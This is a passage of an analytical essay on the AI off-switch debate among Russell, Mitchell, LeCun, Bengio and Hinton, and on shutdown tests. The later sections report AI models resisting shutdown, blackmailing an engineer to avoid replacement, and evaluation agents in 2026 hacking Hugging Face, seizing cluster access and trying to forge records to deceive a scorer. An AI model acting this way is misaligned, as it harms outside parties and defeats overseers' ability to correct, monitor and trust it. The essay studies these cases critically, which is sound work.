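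Mitchell supports her view by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because its thoughts might have no access to the fast circuits underneath them, just as people can't directly use their neurons to add up a grocery bill. Language models partly support his answer, since early ones got long sums wrong while running on chips that do arithmetic very fast. But engineers then let them use calculators. A machine whose thinking has humanlike weaknesses can therefore still use a computer's abilities, a combination Mitchell suspected was a myth.

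### King Midas

Mitchell and Russell debated on 3 February 2021 in *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, a 48-minute episode of the Canadian podcast Munk Debates. Russell argued for the motion in the title and Mitchell argued against it. The organisers described the feared machines as ones that "don't come with an off switch", whereas Russell worries that a machine with an off switch would take steps to stop people using it.

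*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the episode, reports that Mitchell extended her objection by arguing that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete. She said that a machine that used all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that people have, and that nobody should call its intelligence superhuman.

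According to the same commentary, Russell answered that a powerful system could have goals that help or harm people, and that it is very hard to define "good" in a single objective fixed in advance. The first point assumes what Mitchell denies, that intelligence and goals can be separated. The second doesn't answer her claim either, because the machine she describes would work out what we mean without having it written down.

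Russell argued his case with the story of King Midas, according to the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he lost his food and his family. Russell said that we likewise build AI with fixed objectives, such as maximising clicks on a web page, that give no weight to the rest of the world.

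The click algorithm is no threat to Mitchell's position. It knows nothing about people, so she can agree that it does harm and say that this is what happens when a machine isn't intelligent. To answer her, Russell needed an example of something that understands the wish and grants it anyway. The myth contains one. In Ovid's version the god Bacchus is sorry that Midas hasn't asked for something better, but he keeps his promise. He has understood the problem, and it makes no difference to what he does. (LeCun might point out that Bacchus also lets Midas take the wish back.)

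### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's AI laboratory and founded the robot maker iRobot, makes a similar objection. In the sentence that Russell quotes, he says a program couldn't find ways to subvert human society for goals people had set it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them. Russell replies that such behaviour is not only possible but "inevitable", given how Brooks sets up the case:

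1. Brooks supposes that the best plan for achieving the goals causes problems for people.
2. These are problems because they damage something people value.
3. The goals must have left that thing out, or the plan wouldn't have been the best one.
4. The machine may therefore know about the damage and still have no reason to avoid it.

The third step doesn't quite follow, because the goals might have included the thing but given it too little weight. That flaw doesn't help Brooks, but it might help him that "inevitable" applies only to a machine that carries out the best plan for a fixed objective, so Russell is relying on the premise about goals. Mitchell would deny that premise, since the machine she describes picks up its values by living among people. Brooks, as quoted, gives no reason why understanding a problem should lead a machine to avoid causing it.

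Brooks gives different reasons for calm in his own MIT Technology Review essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He complains that people describe future AI as though it were magic, with no limits, which makes their claims impossible to refute. Pinker had the same complaint about superintelligence. The complaint is fair about some predictions, but a machine doesn't need magic to disable a switch. Brooks also argues that evil superintelligences would not appear suddenly. Less belligerent machines would come first, and before them "really grumpy machines", so people would have plenty of experience and time to adjust. A machine that objected to being switched off would be a useful warning, but one that understood people well might realise that objecting would lead them to modify it, and so hide its objection.

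Suppose a phone company trains a system to answer calls and scores it by how many customers it keeps. Of every 100 callers who want to leave, a crude system recognises 60 and talks half of them into staying, so it keeps 30. A better system recognises 90 and keeps 45. It stops more callers from leaving because it understands more of them. Confidence tricksters do much the same. They grew up in human society and often have excellent social judgment, which they use to cheat people.

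The commentary on the debate suggests that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent." Russell meant that a system could flexibly influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. On this view they didn't really disagree, and should have discussed whether machines that are intelligent only in Russell's sense are dangerous. That seems too generous to both of them, because Mitchell's 2019 article made a claim about what engineers can build, which could be false. She claimed that general intelligence can't exist without values and social judgment. A reader's comment beneath the commentary illustrates the difficulty well by pointing out that someone can learn that their parents hoped they would have other desires and still keep the ones they have.

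### The smoker and the locked drawer

To test Mitchell's claim, we can imagine a robot that meets all her conditions, one that understands its owner and cares about what the owner wants. On Monday the owner gives up smoking and asks the robot to keep her cigarettes locked in a drawer until Sunday, whatever she says in the meantime. On Thursday night she tells it to open the drawer. The robot reminds her of Monday's request, and she reaches for its off switch, which would release the lock.

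It isn't obvious what she means. The robot may judge that she will be grateful on Sunday if it keeps the drawer shut, and it may be right. If it acts on that judgment, it will prevent her from switching it off. A good friend might do the same, and some people would thank him for it. But then, whenever the robot thinks it knows better, its owner can't stop it. She can't tell whether its confidence is justified, as with the robot in Russell's off-switch game.

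Mitchell could reply that common sense includes knowing that people want their off switches to work, even on nights like this one, and perhaps a well-trained robot would understand that. But people with common sense disagree about whether to hold a friend to a promise, so intelligence alone doesn't settle the matter. The owner is safe if the robot gives the switch priority over its own view of her interests, and someone has to make sure that it does.

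The claim counts against the cruder disaster stories. A robot that understood its owner and cared about her would not destroy the universe to run an errand. But a request to shut down is usually clear, and a machine that resisted it would not be making the kind of mistake Mitchell has in mind. Better understanding can even make the means premise true, because a machine must know what a shutdown is, and often what its owners are planning, to prevent one.

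### What Mitchell has argued since

Mitchell has kept to her position. In an interview after the debate, she doubted that we understand intelligence well enough to build a superintelligent machine and argued that intelligence can't be separated from socialisation, according to a summary in Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*. Her first reason has become harder to defend, because companies have since built very capable systems without an agreed theory of intelligence. In the 2023 stage debate, she rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future and called talk of it a distraction, according to *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*.

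In December 2022 Mitchell wrote an essay for *Quanta* on what it means to align AI with human values. Mind Matters (2022) quotes her as saying that we may want AI assistants to be less than fully truthful at times, to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe, among "innumerable other hard-to-articulate situations". If the situations are innumerable and hard to articulate, nobody can put them all into an objective, which is much the same point Russell had made to Pinker with his orange sky example. Mitchell concludes that the machine will need to understand people, while Russell concludes that it should remain uncertain about what they want. The conclusions are compatible, and an assistance game needs a machine that does both.

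Mitchell has continued to collect cases in which AI fails to do what people plainly meant. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion with Mitchell at Princeton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls her example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it. ChatGPT produced a picture with an elephant and told her there wasn't one. Narayanan explains that the chatbot was separate from the program that made the image and couldn't see the result. The elephant is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot misunderstood her, because it may have understood the request and passed it to a program that didn't.

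## How Bengio and Hinton came to side against LeCun

In the 2023 stage debate, LeCun and Mitchell faced opponents including Bengio, who had asked LeCun to answer Russell in the Facebook argument four years earlier. By then Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun's two co-winners of the 2018 Turing Award, had taken Russell's side. Both were telling journalists that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to gain control.

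### Bengio reads Russell and carries on

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. The book made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI, and he followed its argument about misalignment "intellectually". But he didn't change his research. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet. He also expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. Ng and Etzioni had made much the same arguments.

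When the New Statesman (2023) told Bengio that his reassuring 2017 TED talk sounded like LeCun, he agreed that he used to say the same thing, "But then came ChatGPT." When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, seemed to reason even better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little besides the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

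Bengio credits Russell with the argument, but he acted on it because of the pace of progress. Russell had argued that people shouldn't wait to address a danger just because it is distant. Bengio accepted the danger but waited anyway, and began making the same argument only after he shortened his forecast for superhuman AI. In June 2023 he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparing for it will take so long. He gave the example of climate change, which people have done little about for decades.

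Still, the arguments had some influence. ChatGPT led Bengio to read more about AI safety, and from this reading he concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable, which a chatbot's ability to write well doesn't show by itself.

Bengio also offers a psychological explanation for his delay. It is painful to suspect that your life's work may do great harm, so people look for reassuring arguments. He suggests that such biases, including his own, may help explain why AI researchers disagree so strongly. This explanation is more courteous than Russell's charge of tribalism but has the same weakness, since LeCun could have a motive for believing his safeguards will work and still be right about them.

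### Hinton's three reasons

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) he gave three reasons:

- PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding.
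- ChatGPT had thousands of times more basic general knowledge than any person, with about 1 trillion connection strengths against the brain's 100 trillion.
- Copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths, which brains can't do.

The third reason is the strongest. If a model has a trillion connection strengths and each takes 16 bits to store, one copy of the model could send them all to another in 16 seconds at a trillion bits a second. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits a second, and at that rate the transfer would take about 13,000 years.

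The second reason is weaker than it looks. Hinton told the New Statesman that perhaps ten trillion of the brain's connections store knowledge, which would reduce the model's disadvantage from a hundredfold to tenfold. Language models are also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their general knowledge may show that they store facts compactly, but a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words.

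The three reasons support the means premise, because a more capable machine has more ways to prevent its shutdown, but none of them is about goals, so they don't show that it would try. Hinton had already told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. At that time he didn't expect AI to match the brain before 2070. When the *New Statesman* asked why this hadn't alarmed him, he answered that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetime. He said that the speed had changed and that it had "become urgent."

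LeCun dismissed Hinton's warnings by tweeting that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". The 2015 remark shows that this was an exaggeration. It was also a poor argument, because Hinton could have been right even if he was new to the subject.

Hinton credits a different colleague than Bengio does. In February 2023 Hinton emailed Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, about the rate of progress, and he says their conversation encouraged him to leave Google and speak out. Neither the New Statesman's profile nor the PBS interview mentions Russell, but Hinton's argument is nearly the same as Russell's. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that a machine able to create its own subgoals would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very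 good subgoal", because control helps with other goals.

### Why Hinton thinks nobody will use the switch

The New Statesman asked Hinton whether people could turn off a machine that threatened them. "No, you can't," he said. "You will be completely dependent on it by then."

This argument differs from Russell's coffee robot because it doesn't require the machine to resist. A hospital might let an AI schedule its operations, order its drugs and watch its patients overnight, then lay off the staff who used to do these jobs. Even with a working off switch, the managers would need a very good reason to use it if doing so would kill ten patients by morning. That would be true even if all four premises were false of this machine. Russell had touched on this in 2019 when he said that nobody could switch off Facebook's platform because of its place in a profitable company. LeCun's plan also has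 an important gap here, since it relies on people to correct faults when they appear, and correcting a fault may mean doing without the machine for a while.

Hinton's suggested remedy is to keep AI permanently dependent on people. That would give a machine a reason to keep some people alive, but not to obey them. His own remark that AI might keep us around for a while to run the power stations shows the difficulty. A machine that needs technicians has a reason to treat them well for now, but also to build robots that can replace them.

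He also said that a digital mind can carry on elsewhere when its hardware dies, so "we've got immortality, but it's not for us". If 10,000 copies of a system are running, each copy has little reason to resist being stopped, because losing one barely affects the goal. But an owner who wants to shut down the whole system has to find every copy.

Hinton answered poorly when the New Statesman asked him for the strongest argument against his position. He replied, "Yann thinks its rubbish", and said that everything depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it says. Hinton thinks it does. But LeCun's main argument for safety, that engineers will build in safeguards, doesn't depend on what ChatGPT understands. A system might understand what it writes and have no reason to avoid shutdown, or understand very little and disable its off switch because its training happened to reward that.

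In the same article, Bengio responded better to LeCun's argument that an objective function can deter a machine from harmful behaviour. He said that in deep learning it is very hard to write a reward that does exactly what its designers want, because "the agent finds loopholes". That is a reason to doubt that LeCun's safeguards will hold.

But Bengio overstated another point when he said AI safety research had shown that self-preservation becomes a goal even if nobody makes it one. In June 2023 the best-known result of this kind was Turner's theorem, which deals with machines that choose optimally. Turner had by then called his own informal account of it practically irrelevant to alignment. The theorem couldn't support Bengio's claim, though later experiments on the shutdown behaviour of real systems could.

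### The Munk Debate of June 2023

Bengio argued his new position in a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). He spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped organise that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Bengio had signed the letter, but Hinton thought a pause was unrealistic and did not sign.

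Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed it, won by gaining more votes than the other side, but accounts differ over how many people they persuaded. The Munk Debates organisers said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinion. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a 4% gain for the opponents, and another account gives a final vote of 61% to 39%, a gain of six points. The voting system had failed in the hall, so the audience reportedly voted by email afterwards, though it is unclear how many did. If people who preferred one side's performance were more likely to reply, that alone could explain such a small shift.

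The motion was also too broad to test the shutdown argument. Tegmark told The Hub before the debate that AI could wipe people out in three ways: a system might pursue a badly chosen goal, somebody might use AI to kill, or companies and armies might hand over decisions one at a time to avoid losing to rivals that did. Only the first has much to do with a machine resisting its off switch. When The Hub asked Bengio what the audience should remember, he began with malicious users. He reached the shutdown argument later, when the interviewer, Rudyard Griffiths, said he couldn't see why an AI would harm anybody. Bengio explained that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, since "you need to survive 'til then", and that it might next decide to control its surroundings, including people.

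That is Russell's argument, stated clearly for beginners. LeCun repeated his old answer about evolution and orangutans to The Hub, and said engineers will build machines "to be subservient to us". On stage he also said AI would be docile and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

This was a step backwards from the 2019 thread, where LeCun had stated the coffee argument accurately and accepted that a machine with a bare objective might protect itself. In 2023 he again answered a claim about dominance, although Bengio's claim was about survival. One viewer who supported the motion wished Bengio or Tegmark had explained instrumental convergence at the start, so that they could return to it whenever LeCun said that AI would have no reason to do harm.

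### An engineering problem

LeCun's better argument was that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He said nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, because nobody had built one, and human-level AI doesn't exist yet either. He said it would arrive gradually. Engineers would first build systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox where they could turn them off, and then make them smarter a little at a time.

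The plan is sensible, but it depends on the off switch at every stage, and engineers learn little about the first machine that can resist being switched off by switching off machines too weak to resist. Turbojet testing doesn't have this problem, because an engine can't deliberately hide its flaws during a stress test.

LeCun added that if AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, "we're just not going to build it". He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then dropped as too dangerous. This is a fair example of restraint, but in the same decade the United States and the Soviet Union were building thousands of nuclear weapons, which were far more dangerous, because neither wanted to be without them. AI that helps a company or an army beat its rivals seems more like the weapons. Hinton made this point when he said nobody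 in a capitalist system can stop Google from competing with Microsoft.

LeCun told The Hub that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could plan and were easier to steer. He said he had a potential solution to the safety problem, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The first statement doesn't give enough support for the second. A viewer who was sceptical about AI doom, and who thought LeCun had otherwise argued well, complained that he might have misled the audience by not saying on stage that the plan was speculative.

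Bengio was also careless in describing LeCun's views. He told The Hub that many experts, including LeCun, thought AI smarter than people could come "in just a few years". But LeCun had told the same interviewer that essential components were missing and that machines wouldn't take over "anytime soon".

LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. LeCun expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves and to control them with safeguards. Mitchell told The Hub that AI systems have no desires and no agency, and she doubted that they would become autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. She was rejecting the premise that AI systems have goals, and she had a good example. The press had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, and lied to him about why it needed help. GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and when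 Mitchell looked into the story, she found that a person had typed in every step and suggested using a hired worker.

Mitchell's example shows how easily a reader can mistake an experimenter's plan for a machine's. It doesn't support LeCun, because the machines he intends to build would make such plans themselves. If Mitchell was right about agency, the audience didn't need LeCun's safeguards, but her reassurance would stop applying if AI developed as he expected.

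The wording of the motion caused some of the disagreement on stage. LeCun accepted that AI could go wrong but answered "no" because he was sure that people would prevent it, while Bengio was not sure and answered "yes". They might have given the same answer to a motion that AI would be dangerous without safeguards, and Bengio could then have asked LeCun why he was so sure of the safeguards.

### Counting heads again in October 2023

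Four months later, LeCun and Bengio were arguing on Facebook again. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, the argument began when LeCun asked experts to speak up if they didn't believe AI threatens extinction. Bengio had recently begun giving more apocalyptic warnings and was calling on world powers to form a group to defend humanity.

LeCun appealed to the number of researchers who agreed with him, as both sides had done in 2015. His appeal was understandable, because public letters with hundreds of famous signatures had appeared that spring and a reader could have taken them for the view of the whole field. But more names on his side would not have shown whether safeguard terms can stop a machine from disabling its switch. Both men could have claimed a majority in the survey that Grace and colleagues ran that month, since most researchers were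 hopeful but also saw some chance of catastrophe.

They still disagreed in February 2026. Fadi Daou, director of the ethics organisation Globethics, spoke with them that month and, in *Safety vs Innovation* (2026), found their divergence more compelling than their agreement. At a summit in New Delhi, LeCun said that machines rivalling human intelligence were still far off, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*. He expected the real breakthrough to come from world models that can deal with the physical world. Hinton had begun to cite language models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he compared current AI to a cute tiger cub.

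### Should the machine have goals at all?

LeCun and Bengio had by now each proposed a design, and they differed on whether an AI should have objectives and act on them. LeCun's objective-driven machine predicts the results of its actions and picks those with the lowest total penalty, including any penalty for breaking its safeguards. Bengio's Scientist AI, which his non-profit LawZero is developing, would have no objectives for what happens in the world and would take no actions. It would form theories to explain its observations, estimate how likely each is, and answer questions with probabilities.

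Suppose an office manager asks such a system how likely the coffee robot is to spill something on the stairs, and it answers 3%. The system has nothing to gain from the robot's success or to lose if the manager switches both of them off, so it has no reason to prevent either.

| | LeCun's objective-driven machine | Bengio's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Plans and carries out actions | Answers questions with probabilities |
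| Goal premise | True by design | False by design |
| Premise its designer denies | Safeguard | Goal |
| What could go wrong | The costs leave out something important, or give it too little weight | Somebody uses its answers to choose actions automatically |

LeCun's best argument against Russell in 2019 was that a trained system carries out its task without regard to the objective used in training. Bengio's proposal depends on this being true, because the finished predictor isn't supposed to act on the world to reduce its errors. LeCun, however, is trying to build machines to which his argument no longer applies.

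LeCun thinks language models are unsafe because nobody can steer them, so he wants to give the machine an explicit objective that lets engineers specify what it must and mustn't do. In Bengio's experience, agents find loopholes in whatever objective engineers write, so he would rather the machine had none. A machine without a goal can still be wrong, but not in order to keep itself switched on.

The strongest objection to the predictor comes from Bengio's own essay of 2023. He warned there that anyone could cheaply turn a dialogue system into an agent that acts on the internet, as a program called AutoGPT had shown, and he told the New Statesman that autonomy is "just a layer". The layer might work like this:

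1. A short program asks the predictor which of several actions is most likely to get the coffee delivered.
2. The predictor answers truthfully that walking past the person near the switch gives a 99% chance and disabling her first gives 100%.
3. The program carries out the action with the highest number.

The predictor has no goal, but the combined system does, like Russell's coffee robot. People have good reasons to add the layer, since a company can charge more for a system that does the work than for one that only describes it. LeCun could now ask Bengio what Bengio asked him in 2019, which was how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed.

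Bengio's answer is to use the predictor as a guard. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the chance that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. In step 3, the guard would estimate the chance of harm to the person and block the action. Bengio's plan is therefore a safeguard like LeCun's, but it has an advantage. Because the guard only predicts, it has no reason to avoid its own shutdown, unlike an AI police officer with a goal, and it can be much cleverer than a simple program that cuts the power.

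Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. If the limit is 1% for each action, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day that each carry a 0.1% chance of harm, the guard will allow all of them and the agent will cause harm about once a day. The limit would have to cover the whole day's actions, and a limit strict enough to do that might stop the agent from doing anything useful.

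A predictor could also acquire something like a goal by accident. Suppose its trainers reward it whenever a forecast comes true, and its owner asks every evening whether she will switch it off tomorrow. If it answers that she certainly will, she may take that as a reason to switch it off, which would make the forecast correct. Training on results like these would teach the system to choose answers for their effects on people. Trainers can avoid this by scoring it only on events its answers couldn't have influenced, but they have to know that this is necessary.

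## Shutdown tests and agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and in 2023 Bengio had hardly any experiments on self-preservation to cite. Since 2025, researchers have threatened language models with shutdown to see what they do. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are language models that can run commands and use software as well as write text, broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to.

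### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A model that avoids shutdown in a test has done what Russell predicted, but perhaps not for the reason he gave. Suppose a model has ten questions to answer and gets a warning after the sixth that someone is about to switch it off. It avoids the shutdown and answers the last four. At least four things could explain this, and an experimenter can roughly distinguish them by changing one detail of the test.

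| Explanation | Why the model carries on | Change that should stop it resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Four more answers bring a higher score | Tell it that the last four questions are worth nothing |
| Imitation | People in stories fight when somebody is about to end their existence | Describe the shutdown as the end of a work session |
| Habit | Training rewarded finished tasks, so it finishes them | Retrain it on tasks where stopping when told earns full marks |
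| Unclear instructions | It has orders to answer every question and orders to allow the shutdown | Tell it which order comes first |

Resistance to shutdown directly confirms Russell's mechanism only if it comes from a goal, because his mechanism requires a machine to compare outcomes and find that it does better by staying on. Habit involves no such comparison. A model that resists out of imitation doesn't need anything to gain, so it might resist even after the tenth question.

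### Palisade's shutdown test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran a test much like this one. A model answered a series of questions, using a command to move to the next. Partway through, it was told that using the command again would start a script that shut it down. Thorstad, who reviewed the experiment in June 2026, explains that Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and situations, and may be hard to eliminate.

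A model that worked like the coffee robot would resist in this position, because shutdown is almost certain, it still has answers to give, and it loses nothing by interfering unless it treats its instructions as a penalty. If every model worked this way, nearly all of them should have resisted. But Thorstad argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The models faced the same kind of test, so the differences between them presumably come from how companies built and trained them. This counts against Russell's use of "necessarily". It weakens the argument in four premises less, because some companies' training may have included a safeguard that others' lacked.

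The measure is also rather loose. A model that found the remaining questions another way and never touched the shutdown script would apparently count as resisting, although it might only have avoided a command it knew would end the task. That would still matter to someone who wanted the machine off, but it would be weaker evidence that the model had set out to disable an off switch.

Thorstad separates three claims that people might draw from such tests:

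- some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations;
- without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably do so too;
- without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad questions whether the evidence supports the last of these. A student who keeps writing after the examiner calls time has broken a rule, but nobody would conclude that she would push the examiner downstairs for another minute. The comparison supports Thorstad's argument only if the model, like the student, has something like concerns beyond finishing its task. The original coffee robot has no such concerns, so for it, breaking a rule and hurting someone differ only in how much it gains.

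### What a clearer instruction changes

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined Palisade's early results in 2025 and attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A model told to finish the questions and to allow a shutdown can't do both, and nobody had said which mattered more. When the researchers told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models complied.

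The added sentence's effect counts heavily against a strong survival instinct, which one sentence would hardly remove. It counts less against Russell's mechanism, because the sentence also changes what the model is trying to achieve, so the same kind of calculation could lead it to avoid shutdown in one case and allow it in the other. Suppose each remaining answer is worth 1 and four remain. Without the sentence, the model gains 4 by avoiding the shutdown. If it treats the sentence as a penalty of 10 for interfering, avoiding the shutdown is worth −6, so it allows the shutdown.

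The added sentence serves the same purpose as LeCun's safeguard term, but in English instead of mathematics. So the reanalysis supports LeCun on the safeguard premise more clearly than it refutes Russell on the rest. Thorstad similarly doubts that Palisade's findings are strong evidence of resistance when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. But someone has to think to add the sentence, and a model that accepts shutdown with a few questions left may behave differently when more is at stake.

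### Blackmail, and Russell's new explanation

In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models a harmless business goal and access to an invented company's email. Depending on the version, the company's plans conflicted with that goal, the company planned to replace the model, or both. The emails also contained a damaging secret about the man responsible for the replacement, and some models used it to blackmail him.

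A model that blackmails someone to protect its assigned goal fits Russell's argument well. The behaviour is harder to interpret when the only threat is replacement. The model may have worked out that it couldn't pursue its goal after being replaced. Or it may have recognised a familiar plot and continued it, since it was trained to continue human writing, which includes many stories where a threatened character finds a compromising letter and uses it for blackmail.

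Russell now emphasises that AI systems imitate humans. At a conference in Delhi in November 2026, he said that until about 2020 the field had tried to build machines that choose actions likely to serve their interests, Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports. Then it "started just imitating human beings". He argued that the people who wrote the training data want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so systems that imitate them will probably acquire the same objectives. He called the results "imitation humans" and cited the blackmail experiment as proof of a very strong self-preservation instinct.

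In 2019 Russell argued that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being shut down, because a fixed objective is enough. Now he was saying that machines have such an instinct and that they got it from humans. The two claims are compatible but need different evidence, and the blackmail experiment alone can't establish that machines learned the instinct by imitating people. It also doesn't establish that the instinct is "very strong", since many of Palisade's results point the other way and a clearer instruction made a large difference.

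Russell's new argument is also closer to what LeCun told the BBC in 2015, that machines wouldn't have human drives unless people put them in. Russell argues that people did put them in, almost always without meaning to, by training AI on text full of those drives. LeCun was right that such a drive would have to come from somewhere, but wrong to find this reassuring.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model resists shutdown because it has copied frightened people, its makers might remove the behaviour by choosing its training text more carefully or training it not to resist. But if it resists because shutdown would prevent it from giving four answers, the incentive returns with every new task.

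### The break-in of July 2026

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a large evaluation of its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that many agents had received impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into in the specified way. One stuck agent found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used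 this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

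According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then returned to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

### What the agents were after

The early explanation was that the agents were simply cheating on the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

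Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to find answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had got its flag and fail those that had used a forbidden method, so they set out to deceive it.

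Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past a check that they wrongly believed was part of the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the string it already had and received full marks.

The incident was an accidental test of safeguard terms, because the agents wrongly believed that their objective contained a penalty for cheating and that an AI judge would apply it by reading the record of their actions. An honest agent would have stopped or reported that its task was impossible. Instead, at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record, and about 7% managed small trial forgeries. The imagined penalty pushed them towards hiding the cheating. Bengio had warned LeCun in 2019 that a system trained against a judge learns to exploit the judge's errors.

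LeCun's defenders could answer that the penalty was too small, since an agent caught cheating would have scored 0, the same as one that failed honestly. Cheating was therefore worth trying at any chance of success. If getting caught scored −10 and a pass scored 1, an agent should cheat only when it expected to escape detection more than 10 times in 11. That would probably deter most cheating, but an agent that thought it could fool the judge completely would still have no reason not to cheat.

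### Evidence for the goal premise

LeCun said in 2019 that a trained system carries out its task without regard to the objective, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that invents new strategies in the real world. In July 2026, agents divided up the work, built shared tools and switched approaches when one failed. Some also wrote out comparisons much like the coffee robot's. One agent prepared a trick to use on the scorer but dropped it because it estimated that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%.

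Language models write such reasoning before they act, but it may not describe everything that produces the action. It also helps to read words such as "believed" and "wanted" carefully, since in these reports they summarise what agents wrote and did. Still, a system that writes down the odds and then acts on them is behaving as the goal premise describes.

The incident is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. OpenAI notes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. These are the kinds of intermediate goals Omohundro and Bostrom expected. But the thesis is about agents with very different final goals, and although these agents had different tasks, nearly all were trying to get a pass from the same scorer.

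### Agents that ended their own runs

OpenAI's account and the main findings of Wijk and colleagues describe agents deciding whether to risk ending their own runs, but neither includes an agent trying to stop people from switching it off.

Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to submit its work early or damage its own task beyond repair. Agents recruited others for these experiments, often ones that had little time left or had already seen a forbidden flag and so expected to fail. One coordinator approved an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

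Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that ending its run would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. If it cares only about its own score, it should carry on, because a 2% chance is better than none. If it counts everyone's passes equally, it should volunteer to stop, because that adds 3 expected passes and loses only 0.02. An agent that cares only about its own score but thinks it has no chance of passing is indifferent between the two.

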